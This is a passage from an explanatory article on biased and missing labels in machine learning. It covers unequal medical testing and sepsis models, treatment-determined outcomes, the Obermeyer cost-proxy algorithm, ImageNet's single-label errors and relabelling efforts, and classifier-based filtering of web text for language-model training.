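Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in group A are at high risk, compared with 400 of 1,000 in group B. A hospital that tests every high-risk patient and nobody else tests 20% of group A and 40% of group B. The rates differ, but neither group is undertested. Another hospital tests 300 patients in each group, so the overall rates are equal. In group A it tests all 200 high-risk patients and 100 others, but in group B it tests 300 of the 400 high-risk patients and no others. Group B is then undertested compared with group A at both levels of risk.

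Undertesting distorts the labels only when doctors miss cases as a result. If the untested patients were all healthy, their labels are correct.

### When the ranking survives

Chang and colleagues worked out when missed cases make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. They measured accuracy by the AUC within each group and by a cross-group AUC, the chance that an ill patient from one group outranks a healthy patient from the other. They assumed that tests are always accurate.

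In the simplest of the three settings they considered, both groups have the same mix of features, and patients with the same features have the same risk. Unequal testing then produces no gap in performance between the groups, because a model without group membership as an input cannot distinguish them.

In another setting, patients with the same features still have the same risk, whichever group they belong to, but one group has more high-risk patients, perhaps because of poverty or poor access to care. The theory predicts no gap if doctors apply the stricter testing standard to the lower-risk group, but a gap can appear if they apply it to the higher-risk group.

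In the remaining setting, the same features mean different risks in different groups. Women having a heart attack, for example, may have different symptoms from men. The ranking within each group stays correct under a condition that Chang and colleagues call "parallel boundaries", which means that doctors deciding whom to test weigh each symptom in proportion to its contribution to the risk of disease. Suppose that fever and a fast pulse contribute equally to the risk of an infection. If doctors test everyone whose combined fever and pulse exceed some level, every case they miss is at lower risk than every case they catch, so the ranking stays correct. If they look only at fever, they miss people with a very fast pulse and a slight fever, some of whom are at higher risk than people who were tested. The same principle applied to the marking of applicants, where the ranking stayed correct as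 long as the chance of a mark rose with the chance of being good.

The condition is strict, so Chang and colleagues also ran simulations. For the setting where one group had a higher risk, they generated patients with ten features and counted anyone with a risk score above 5 as ill. Simulated doctors tested everyone above a threshold, which could differ between the groups, and a random 5% of the rest. Doctors using a threshold of 5 therefore found every case, while those using 7 missed many. The researchers then trained a model on 2,000 patients, with the untested labelled healthy, and used it to rank 20,000 new ones. They repeated this 100 times.

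| Threshold, lower-risk group | Threshold, higher-risk group | AUC, lower-risk group | AUC, higher-risk group | Cross-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.039 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.166 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.093 |

Undertesting the lower-risk group hardly harmed the rankings, even though doctors missed nearly all of its cases, but undertesting the higher-risk group harmed them a lot. This is partly because the threshold of 7 mislabelled 68% of the higher-risk group and only 26% of the lower-risk group, since most people in the higher-risk group were ill. Few diseases are that common among hospital patients, so the size of the effect may be different in real data.

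The table also shows that when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the AUC fell in both groups, and fell further in the lower-risk group, even though doctors had caught every case there. This is probably because most ill people in the lower-risk group have scores only a little above 5. The model was trained on many people from the higher-risk group with such scores, nearly all labelled healthy, so it ranks people with those scores low. When doctors applied the strict threshold to both groups, the model ranked patients in each group better than when they applied it to the higher-risk group alone. But doctors also left more patients undiagnosed, which the AUC does not measure.

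All this assumes that the model is not given each patient's group. In the theory for the setting with different symptoms, the model does use the group as a feature. The corresponding simulation included runs in which the two groups differed only in testing. At the strictest threshold, an ill patient from the undertested group outranked a healthy patient from the other group only 62% of the time, while an ill patient from the other group outranked a healthy patient from the undertested group 99.9% of the time. The model had learned to give the undertested group lower scores, as in the example of the 500 applicants in each group.

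Chang and colleagues then changed how four of the ten features determined illness in one group, while doctors kept using the testing rule that suited the other group. The largest change increased the difference in AUC between the groups from 0.002 to 0.134 with the most generous threshold, and from 0.143 to 0.266 with the strictest. Doctors who apply the same rule to everyone can therefore still produce unequal labels if the rule is based on how the disease looks in one group.

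### Testing rates in hospital records

Chang and colleagues compared testing rates in 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that many developers use to train clinical models. The table gives the share of admissions with at least one test of each kind. The X-ray figures cover only 2011 to 2016.

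| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Blood count with types of white cell | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| Basic metabolic panel | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| BNP (heart failure) | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Troponin T (heart damage) | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| D-dimer (blood clots) | 0.21% | 0.25% |

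Doctors tested Black patients significantly less often in seven of the nine comparisons, and the differences for troponin and D-dimer could be due to chance. The gap in blood cultures matters for sepsis models because patients without a culture count as free of sepsis. If patients with sepsis went without a culture as often as everyone else in their racial group, the training data would include about 14% fewer sepsis cases among Black patients than among White patients, even if the true rates were the same.

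These figures show disparate censorship but not undertesting, because they do not compare patients at equal risk. White patients may have been older, or may have come in more often with complaints that call for blood tests. But if Black patients were sicker on average when they arrived, the shortfall in testing among equally ill patients would be larger than the table suggests.

A fairer comparison pairs patients who arrive in a similar condition. *Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) matched each Black emergency patient at two American teaching hospitals with a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency on arrival). Matched patients can still differ in ways that a triage score does not capture. Another option is a statistical method called a threshold test, which estimates separately for each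 group how high a patient's risk must be before doctors order a test.

### Inferring the missing results

Two of the three researchers later proposed a way to train a model despite unequal testing. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, start with one model that predicts illness, trained on tested patients, and another that predicts who gets a test. Each untested patient receives the illness model's estimate as a fractional label, much as lenders do with refused applicants in fuzzy augmentation. The illness model then trains again on everyone, with an added penalty. For an untested patient with fractional label Q, whose chance of getting a test was t, training looks for the estimate p that minimises

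−Q·log(p) − (1−Q)·log(1−p) − Q·log(1−p·t).

Without the last term, the best estimate would be Q. The last term is a penalty that grows with p·t, the probability that such a patient would be ill and also get a test. The higher this probability, the less likely it is that the patient would have no positive result. If Q is 0.40, the best estimate is 0.30 when doctors test 90% of such patients, and 0.39 when they test 10%. Chang and Wiens intend the penalty to offset the way ordinary training tends to overestimate the risk of illness in the kinds of patients doctors often test. Tested patients keep their real results, and the two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

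In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the patients and were twice as likely to test patients from the group that was half as likely to be ill. Chang and Wiens repeated the simulation with different rules linking the features to the disease.

| Training method | Median AUC | Worst AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Count the untested as healthy | 0.657 | below 0.623 |
| Train on tested patients only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
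| Infer the missing results | 0.787 | 0.768 |

Training on tested patients gave a better ranking in the typical run, but it sometimes failed badly, while the new method never did. The new method also had the smallest typical difference between the groups' ROC curves, which plot the share of ill patients a model catches against its rate of false alarms. Its advantage depended on how many patients doctors tested. When they tested very few, every method left a large gap between the groups, and when they tested most, training on the tested patients was good enough.

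The simulated doctors acted only on information in the file. The new method depends on this as much as training on tested patients does, and it learns nothing about the kinds of patients doctors never test.

Chang and Wiens also used real records of 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as the truth, then hid some of them according to invented testing rules based on a standard sepsis checklist. In the main comparison, their method reached a median AUC of 0.620, higher than any of the eight other methods. This was close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the true labels, which was itself weak. Three of the other methods had a smaller gap between Black and White patients, though one of these, trained on a single racial group, had an AUC of 0.342, worse than guessing.

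### Using what is known about a disease

Public-health researchers often know how common a disease is, whereas lenders rarely know how many refused applicants would have repaid. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) uses known disease rates to constrain a model's predictions for untested patients.

The study included 54,746 women aged up to 45 in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Hardly any of the others were diagnosed. Based on national statistics, the expected rate for the whole group was about 2%. The tested women account for 0.51 × 3%, or about 1.5 percentage points, so the remaining half a point must come from the 49% who had no mammogram. The rate among these untested women is roughly 1%. Counting them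 as healthy would put it near zero, and assuming they resembled the tested women would put it at 3%.

The model also allows for signs of illness that doctors noticed but nobody recorded. It has three parts:

r = β·x + z

Pr(cancer) = σ(r)

Pr(test) = σ(α·r + δ·x)

Here x is the list of recorded features, z is everything unrecorded that affects risk, and σ turns a number into a probability, as in the lending example. The term α measures how strongly testing follows risk. The weights in δ measure how far testing departs from risk, as when a clinic tests one ethnic group less often than another at equal risk.

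Test results alone are not enough to estimate these quantities well, so Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The first is the known overall rate of disease. The second, which they call the expertise constraint, sets some of the weights in δ to zero, on the assumption that doctors and patients respond to the corresponding features only because they affect risk. The researchers leave the weights for race, income, genetic risk and age free, since these might influence testing in other ways.

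Without the known rate, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls among women up to 45, contrary to medical evidence. British screening invites women from the age of 50, so a younger woman who has a mammogram usually has a particular reason. The youngest tested women were therefore at much higher risk than untested women of their age. With the overall rate fixed at 2%, the model could no longer assign the same high risk to young, untested women, and the false trend disappeared.

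The estimates for untested women were harder to check, because nobody knew which of them had cancer. Some returned for a later visit. Among these women, the fifth with the highest estimated risk had a cancer rate of 4.1% during follow-up, against 1.6% in the lowest fifth, though women who return may differ from those who do not. The AUC was 0.63 for both tested women and returning untested women, about the same as for established breast-cancer models with similar features. The model's estimates also suggested that women at high genetic risk had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted, possibly because neither they nor their doctors knew about the risk. The estimates suggested the same for Black and Asian women, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

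If a whole country undertests for a disease, its official rate will be too low, and a model tied to that rate will have the same error. A single national rate also doesn't determine how cases divide between two groups. The model's estimate of that split depends on the rest of the model, including the choice of which features doctors are supposed to ignore.

### When treatment decides the outcome

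A medical decision can prevent an outcome from happening, not just leave it unrecorded. Many people whose hearts have been restarted after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If doctors and family expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody can learn whether the patient would have woken up. A developer who labels that death as a failure to recover trains the model to predict when life support will be withdrawn. If doctors then withdraw life support because the model predicts no recovery, the resulting deaths will appear to confirm its predictions.

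Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients at one American hospital. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital and 342 did badly. Among the other 1,429 patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew treatment, and 562 suffered organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could judge whether their brains would recover. Counting all 1,429 as failures gives a recovery rate of 29%, while leaving them out gives 68%.

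An earlier project had asked medical experts what would have happened to these patients with continued treatment. Between three and five experts read a summary of each case and chose one of seven answers, from no chance of recovery to more likely than not. Most answers were 1% or less, though a minority were much higher. Shen and colleagues averaged the answers for each patient and trained models to match both these averages and the known outcomes. They varied the weights on the averages and on known bad outcomes.

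They tested the models separately on the two kinds of patients. For patients with known outcomes, they used the AUC and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better). For the rest, they measured the average distance between the prediction and the experts' estimate.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts |
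|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUC is almost the same in every row, but it measures only how well the models rank patients with known outcomes, so a developer relying on it would miss how much the models differ on the remaining patients. For those patients, the model trained on known outcomes differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points, usually because its estimates were far more optimistic. That could affect decisions about life support, since a 1% chance and a 40% chance lead to very different conversations with a family.

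Matching the experts made the predictions much less accurate. Giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68% chance of recovery would produce a Brier score of about 0.218, better than that of either expert-guided model in the table. A simpler expert-guided model, built from decision trees, scored better still, at 0.173, with an average distance of 0.164 from the experts. The model that followed the experts most closely also predicted a very low chance of recovery for almost everyone, including patients whom the experts had given a better chance.

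Shen and colleagues treat the experts' answers as informed guesses and do not recommend a particular balance. The experts may share the pessimism that led other clinicians to withdraw treatment, and a model that matched them would then repeat the error. The same problem arises when judges all jail the same kind of defendant, but here no lenient decision-maker can supply the missing outcomes for patients who have already died. The research could still be useful in hospitals that wait longer before withdrawing treatment, where some patients' outcomes would show whether the experts' guesses were too low.

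### Cost as a stand-in for need

Labels can also mislead when every patient has one. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one they care about. In the best-known medical example, developers wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, but trained an algorithm to predict which patients would cost the most.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the scores, inputs and outcomes of a commercial algorithm used at a large teaching hospital. Hospitals use such tools to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, these tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The study did not name the algorithm or its developer (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*,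 Scientific American).

Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with patients' health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and measurements such as blood pressure.

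At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than White patients with the same score, according to a summary by NIHCM, an American health-research foundation. If the hospital had chosen patients so that Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill, the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

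The cause was lower spending on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $1,000 of spending for a White patient and $800 for a Black patient, perhaps because the Black patient finds it harder to get appointments. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly and selects everyone above $3,800 would then select White patients with more than 3.8 conditions, but Black patients only if they had more than 4.75.

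The hospital's averages show the same pattern. Black patients averaged 1.9 active conditions and White patients 1.2, a difference of 58%, but their care cost only 12% more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals spend $1,801 less a year on Black patients. That figure makes sense only as a comparison of equally ill people, since Black patients' average cost was higher.

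The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a measure of health that the algorithm had not been trained to predict. Comparing the groups' shares would not have revealed it. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and nearly 18% of those automatically identified, so the algorithm seemed to favour them. Checking the predictions against later costs would not have revealed the bias either, because the costs were real and the algorithm had predicted them, as it was trained to do.

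The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering nearly 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The researchers then retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the bias by 84%, HealthExec reported. That would leave about 7,800 excess conditions. The fix required no new patients and no estimates of missing outcomes, because the hospital's records already contained a better label.

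In a reply quoted by Healthcare Finance News, the developer's side called the researchers' conclusions misleading because the cost model was "just one of many data elements" meant to guide selection, along with doctors' knowledge of their patients. But this hospital automatically identified for the programme any patient who scored above the 97th percentile. Doctors had a say over patients with lower scores, but the programme as a whole was 18.2% Black, so their judgement seems to have done little to correct the imbalance.

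Choosing a different label would not fix undertesting. Chang and colleagues point out that a sepsis label already measures the right thing, but doctors test for sepsis more often in some groups than in others. Conversely, testing more patients or reweighting the data would not have helped an algorithm trained to predict cost, because every patient's cost was already on file.

The two problems can still occur together. A chronic condition enters a patient's record only after somebody diagnoses it. If doctors test Black patients less often than equally ill White patients, a label that counts diagnoses will also understate Black patients' needs, and the true difference at the 97th percentile will be larger than one condition. Developers who replace cost with a measure of health therefore need to check who was tested.

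## ImageNet: one tag per picture, every other tag wrong

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to train and compare programs that recognise objects. The standard version has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures, on which researchers usually test their models. Each picture has only one label, so if a photograph of a laptop on a desk is labelled "desk", the usual training method counts "laptop" as wrong, along with the other 998 categories. Researchers have been able to count the missed objects by looking at the pictures again, whereas they cannot go back and release a jailed defendant to see what the defendant would have done.

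### How the pictures got their labels

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that ImageNet's builders started with category names and searched for matching pictures. They entered each name and its synonyms into several image search engines, sometimes adding a broader term ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check the results. Each worker saw a definition of the category and a set of candidate pictures, and selected the pictures that showed an example of it. To keep the scenes varied, the instructions encouraged workers to select a picture however many other objects it showed. The builders kept a picture if a convincing majority of its voters had selected it.

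The search query therefore fixed the label before anyone looked at the picture, and the workers could only accept or reject that label. The photograph of the laptop on the desk would be labelled "desk" or "laptop" depending on which search found it.

Asking about every category in every picture would have taken 1.28 billion yes-or-no questions for the training pictures alone, even with one worker per question. For a separate task with only 200 categories, Russakovsky and colleagues did list every object in some of the pictures, but they had to group the questions to make the work affordable.

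They also checked 1,500 test pictures and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. Precision is the share of the given labels that are right, so objects that are present but unlabelled don't affect it.

### The effect of proposing an answer

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested how much the wording of the workers' task had influenced the labels. They took 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each category. For each picture, they combined the original label with the guesses of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels. They then asked workers the original question, whether the picture contained the labelled thing, separately for each label.

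For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original one. They often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, for a picture of a single object. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who sees a small terrier labelled with one breed's name has little reason to reject that label.

Next, the researchers showed new workers the most widely accepted labels for each picture together. The workers had to choose one label for each distinct object and say which object was the main one. Seeing the alternatives, they settled on far fewer labels per object. They found objects from two or more categories in 2,156 of the pictures, over a fifth. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the one ImageNet had labelled. For example, ImageNet used the label "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, for pictures where the soldier's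 uniform was more prominent.

The 40% figure shows that the workers' check was weak, so the search engines' mistakes could easily get past it. It is not an error rate, because these workers were not experts and the search engine may have found the right breed even when they could not recognise it.

### How training penalises the other 999 categories

An ImageNet classifier computes a score z for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

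p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_1000)).

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p_t, where t is the labelled category. Substituting the formula for p gives

loss = −z_t + log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_1000)).

The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as a score rises, and training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. For the labelled category, the gradient is p_t − 1, where p_t is the probability the model gave that category. This is negative, so training raises the score. For every other category, the gradient is p_k, the probability the model gave it, which is positive, so training lowers all of those scores.

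Suppose the picture is labelled "desk", and the model gives desk a probability of 0.50 and laptop 0.45. The last row of the table shows the result if one training step changed each score by the size of its gradient.

| | Desk | Laptop | Other 998 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | −0.50 | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| Probability after | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

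Nine tenths of the downward push falls on "laptop", even though there is a laptop in the picture. A category with a probability near zero gets hardly any push, so the penalty is largest where the model has detected an unlabelled object. The loss keeps falling until "desk" has a probability of 1 and "laptop" 0, although nobody labelled the picture as having no laptop.

Over many pictures, the model learns how often each label was used. Suppose ImageNet had 1,000 nearly identical pictures of laptops on desks, 600 found by searching for desks and 400 by searching for laptops. If p is the probability the model gives to "laptop", the gradient on the laptop score is p for the 600 and p − 1 for the 400. The average is p − 0.4, so training settles at p = 0.4, even though every picture contains a laptop. As with the starred job applications, the model estimates the probability that the label was applied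 instead of the probability that the object is there.

If something in a picture reveals which search found it, the model can learn that too. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) looked at pictures labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct answers would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the leading models matched it 71% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues also found that models matched the label more often than random choice would, even on pictures where people considered a different object the main one, so the computer's prominence may not fully explain the result.

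Duplicate photographs in ImageNet show how strongly one correct label can count against another. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 validation photographs also appear in the training set, each under a different label. Most show several objects or easily confused categories, such as similar dog breeds. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, matched the validation label on 76.0% of all validation pictures but only 26.9% of these. When the researchers removed the copies from the training set and retrained the model, it matched 40.2%. Of the 331 copies for which they had fuller labels, 219 had a training label that was also correct.

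### Separate questions and unknown answers

A model can instead treat each category as its own yes-or-no question. It converts the category's score z into a probability s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and the probabilities for different categories need not add up to 1. The loss is −log s for a category that is present and −log(1 − s) for one that is absent. The gradient of the loss with respect to z is s − 1 if the category is present and s if it is absent.

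This change alone does not remove the penalty. If the model gives laptop 0.70 and training counts every unlabelled category as absent, the gradient is +0.70 and the score still falls. If training treats laptop as unknown and skips it, the gradient is zero. If someone checks the picture and adds the laptop label, the gradient is −0.30 and the score rises.

Several methods skip unknown categories in this way. *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (2021) records each category as present, absent or unknown and describes a loss that is zero for the unknown ones. *Learning a Deep ConvNet for Multi-label Classification with Partial Labels* (2019) also rescales the loss so that a picture with ten known answers counts as much as one with a thousand.

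*Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) points out that skipping unknown answers fails if the only known answers are "present", because a model can then fit the data perfectly by answering yes to everything. ImageNet's standard labels are all "present". Its builders also knew that some objects were absent, because workers had rejected many of the search results. Russakovsky and colleagues used rejected pictures as negative examples for their 200-category task, but the 1,000-category collection leaves those pictures out.

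*Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification* (2022) describes a compromise for such data. In its experiments, a model that counted unknown categories as absent first learned from the correct labels and only later memorised the false absences. If the model gives an unlabelled laptop in the picture a probability of 0.70, counting it as absent adds 1.20 to the loss, while an absent sofa at 0.02 adds only 0.02. The method therefore treats an unusually large loss on an unlabelled category as a sign of a missed object, and changes how that category counts. But a confident mistake by the model also produces a large loss, and the method may treat it as a missed object too.

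### Checking the supposed errors

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation pictures in 2020. They started with 19 models to suggest labels, then kept six whose suggestions still covered about 97% of the labels that experts had chosen on a sample. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without further checks. Five people judged each suggested label for the other 24,889 pictures. The resulting set, known as ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and none for the other 3,163.

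The original labels were right 90.0% of the time when judged by the new ones, slightly less often than the best single model, at 90.6%. Progress also looked slower on the new labels. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

The researchers also asked people to review answers that the original labels marked wrong, and the reviewers judged a significant fraction of them correct. Beyer and colleagues give the exact shares only in a chart. They conclude that ReaL removed more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

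In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five researchers review all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model made on a different set of 20,000 validation pictures, which already had multiple labels. The panel sometimes searched the web for evidence. In one case, they identified a city from a bridge in the background and confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi there. They concluded that 298 of the 676 (44%) were correct, unclear or the fault of the label. They also reviewed 198 answers from a second model that nobody had checked before, and found 82 correct and another 10 with faulty labels, together 46%.

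Many of the other errors were real. The panel classed 155 of the first model's 378 remaining mistakes as major, meaning a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model identified pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

Both studies could miss labelling errors that the models repeated. Beyer and colleagues did not review pictures on which all the models agreed with the original label, and Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only the models' apparent mistakes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by relabelling all 50,000 validation pictures from scratch. They trained seven annotators, who recorded the objects that stood out at first sight. The table is based on their counts.

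| What the picture shows | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the labelled category | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| The labelled category and others | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Other categories, but not the labelled one | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| None of the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The pictures in the second row have a correct label but also have missed positives. Those in the last two rows, about 12% of the total, have a wrong label. Russakovsky and colleagues found a figure of 0.3% when they checked the test set. Part of the difference may be because a label can look right until someone compares it with the alternatives. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a feather boa labelled "quill".

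The measured share of pictures with several labels depends on how hard people look. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts it at about 16% using ReaL, about half of Volkov and colleagues' 33%, and at about 48% for ImageNetV2, a later collection that imitated ImageNet's procedure. Volkov and colleagues' annotators had no expert knowledge of wildlife and saw suggestions from models, which may have influenced them.

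The new labels also raised some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. The new scoring accepts any object in the picture, so one would expect every model to gain. EVA-02 probably gained so little because it had already learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tends to use. In an earlier test on 625 categories, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found gains of up to 10.8% for general-purpose models, and attributed much of their apparent weakness to poor labels and flawed testing.

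### Relabelling the training pictures

Correcting the validation labels improves the test but doesn't change the training data. Checking 1.28 million training pictures by hand would cost too much, so researchers have used models instead. Beyer and colleagues discarded the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels differed from a strong model's predictions. When they also trained ResNet-50 to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each label, and trained it for ten times as long as usual, its accuracy on ReaL rose from 82.5% to 84.1%. With the original labels and the usual loss, the longer training reduced accuracy to 81.6%, which fits the idea that models memorise wrong labels late in training.

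*Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) used a strong classifier to produce a map of likely labels for each training picture, so that a photograph labelled "ox" could also count as showing a barn and a fence. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the original validation labels by 1.4 percentage points, to 78.9%.

Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, went further and produced a list of labels for every training picture, with each label tied to a region. Their software first outlined likely objects without using any labels. They then trained a small classifier only on the regions that the 2021 label maps matched to the picture's original label, because giving every region that label would have taught the classifier to call the laptop a desk. When they applied the classifier to all the outlined regions, over 20% of the pictures received more than one confident label.

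The new labels can be fractions. If the classifier gives the laptop's region 0.72, the training target for the laptop label is 0.72. If the model predicts 0.70, the gradient on that score is −0.02, compared with +0.70 when an unlabelled laptop counts as absent.

ResNet-50 trained on these labels reached 85.6% on ReaL, compared with 84.0% for the original labels and 85.0% for the 2021 method. Down-weighting large losses, as in the 2022 compromise, reached only 84.2%. The table splits the results by the number of ReaL labels per picture. It uses mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, with 100 as a perfect score.

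| ReaL labels | Pictures | Original training labels | New training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,394 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 5,408 | 71.1 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 1,319 | 61.7 | 65.3 |
| 4 or more | 716 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

The new ImageNet labels also improved results on COCO, a collection in which each picture can have several labels. Chen and colleagues trained models first on ImageNet and then on COCO. With the new labels, the COCO score of ViT-small rose from 79.1 to 83.3, and that of a larger model, ViT-large, rose from 84.8 to 86.4. ViT-large also improved on ReaL, but its score on ImageNet's original validation labels fell from 84.6% to 84.3%, so a developer who tested it only on those labels would have rejected the better training data.

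The automatic labels also contain errors. The classifier gives each region a single label, so a machine that fits both of ImageNet's labels "laptop" and "notebook computer" gets only one of them. It also cannot label an object that the software failed to outline. Chen and colleagues had people check only 250 pictures. From these they estimate that ReaL missed a valid label on about 12% of pictures, and that their method correctly added it in 84% of those cases.

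### When one label is enough

One label does little harm when a picture shows one object, because the other 999 categories are correctly counted as absent. By Volkov and colleagues' count, most ImageNet pictures show one object. Accordingly, the new training labels added only 0.7 points on pictures with one ReaL label, compared with more than 3 points on the others.

Giving each picture only one tag does less harm if users want only one correct answer. Tsipras and colleagues found that models scored over 10 percentage points lower on pictures with several objects than on those with one. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture, so the models had mostly been naming an object that was there.

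The harm is greater for someone who wants every photograph that contains a laptop. Suppose ImageNet's searches gave the label "laptop" to 95% of pictures of a laptop alone, but to only 40% of pictures of a laptop and a desk. The model would learn to score a clear picture of a laptop on a desk at 0.40. A blurred picture of a single object with a 60% chance of being a laptop would score 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and rank higher.

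A single label is least adequate when most pictures have several correct descriptions. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) relabelled the 25,200 test pictures in imSitu, a collection whose labels are verbs describing what is happening. Eight annotators worked from 100 suggestions per picture and raised the total number of labels to about 119,000. The original labels had therefore left out nearly four correct verbs per picture on average.

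## Filtering web text: ordinary writing counted as low quality

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. Most of the text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive, such as menus, stray computer code and privacy policies that thousands of sites have copied, is of little use for training. The archive also contains pornography and hate speech. Developers therefore filter it, many with a classifier that scores each page for quality. The classifier needs examples of good and bad pages, but developers usually collect only the good ones.

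OpenAI filtered web text this way for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes the filter. The good examples came from Wikipedia, books, and articles that Reddit users had linked to in popular posts. A logistic regression learned to tell these apart from a random sample of Common Crawl by their words and short phrases. Nobody had judged the pages in the random sample to be bad, and some were surely well written, but training pushed all their scores down.

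GPT-3's developers softened the effect by sampling pages according to their scores instead of applying a cutoff, so a page with a low score still had some chance of entering the training data (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024, *AboutMe*).

### Later filters with the same design

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared filters by training identical language models on the text that each filter selected. Its best classifier also learned to distinguish a chosen collection of good text from a random sample of the web, using about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples: highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and instructions with AI-written answers. The other half were random web pages from which the researchers had already removed spam and duplicates, so they probably contained more decent writing than GPT-3's sample did.

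The table gives results for models with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The score is an average across 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Text marked as good | Share of pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
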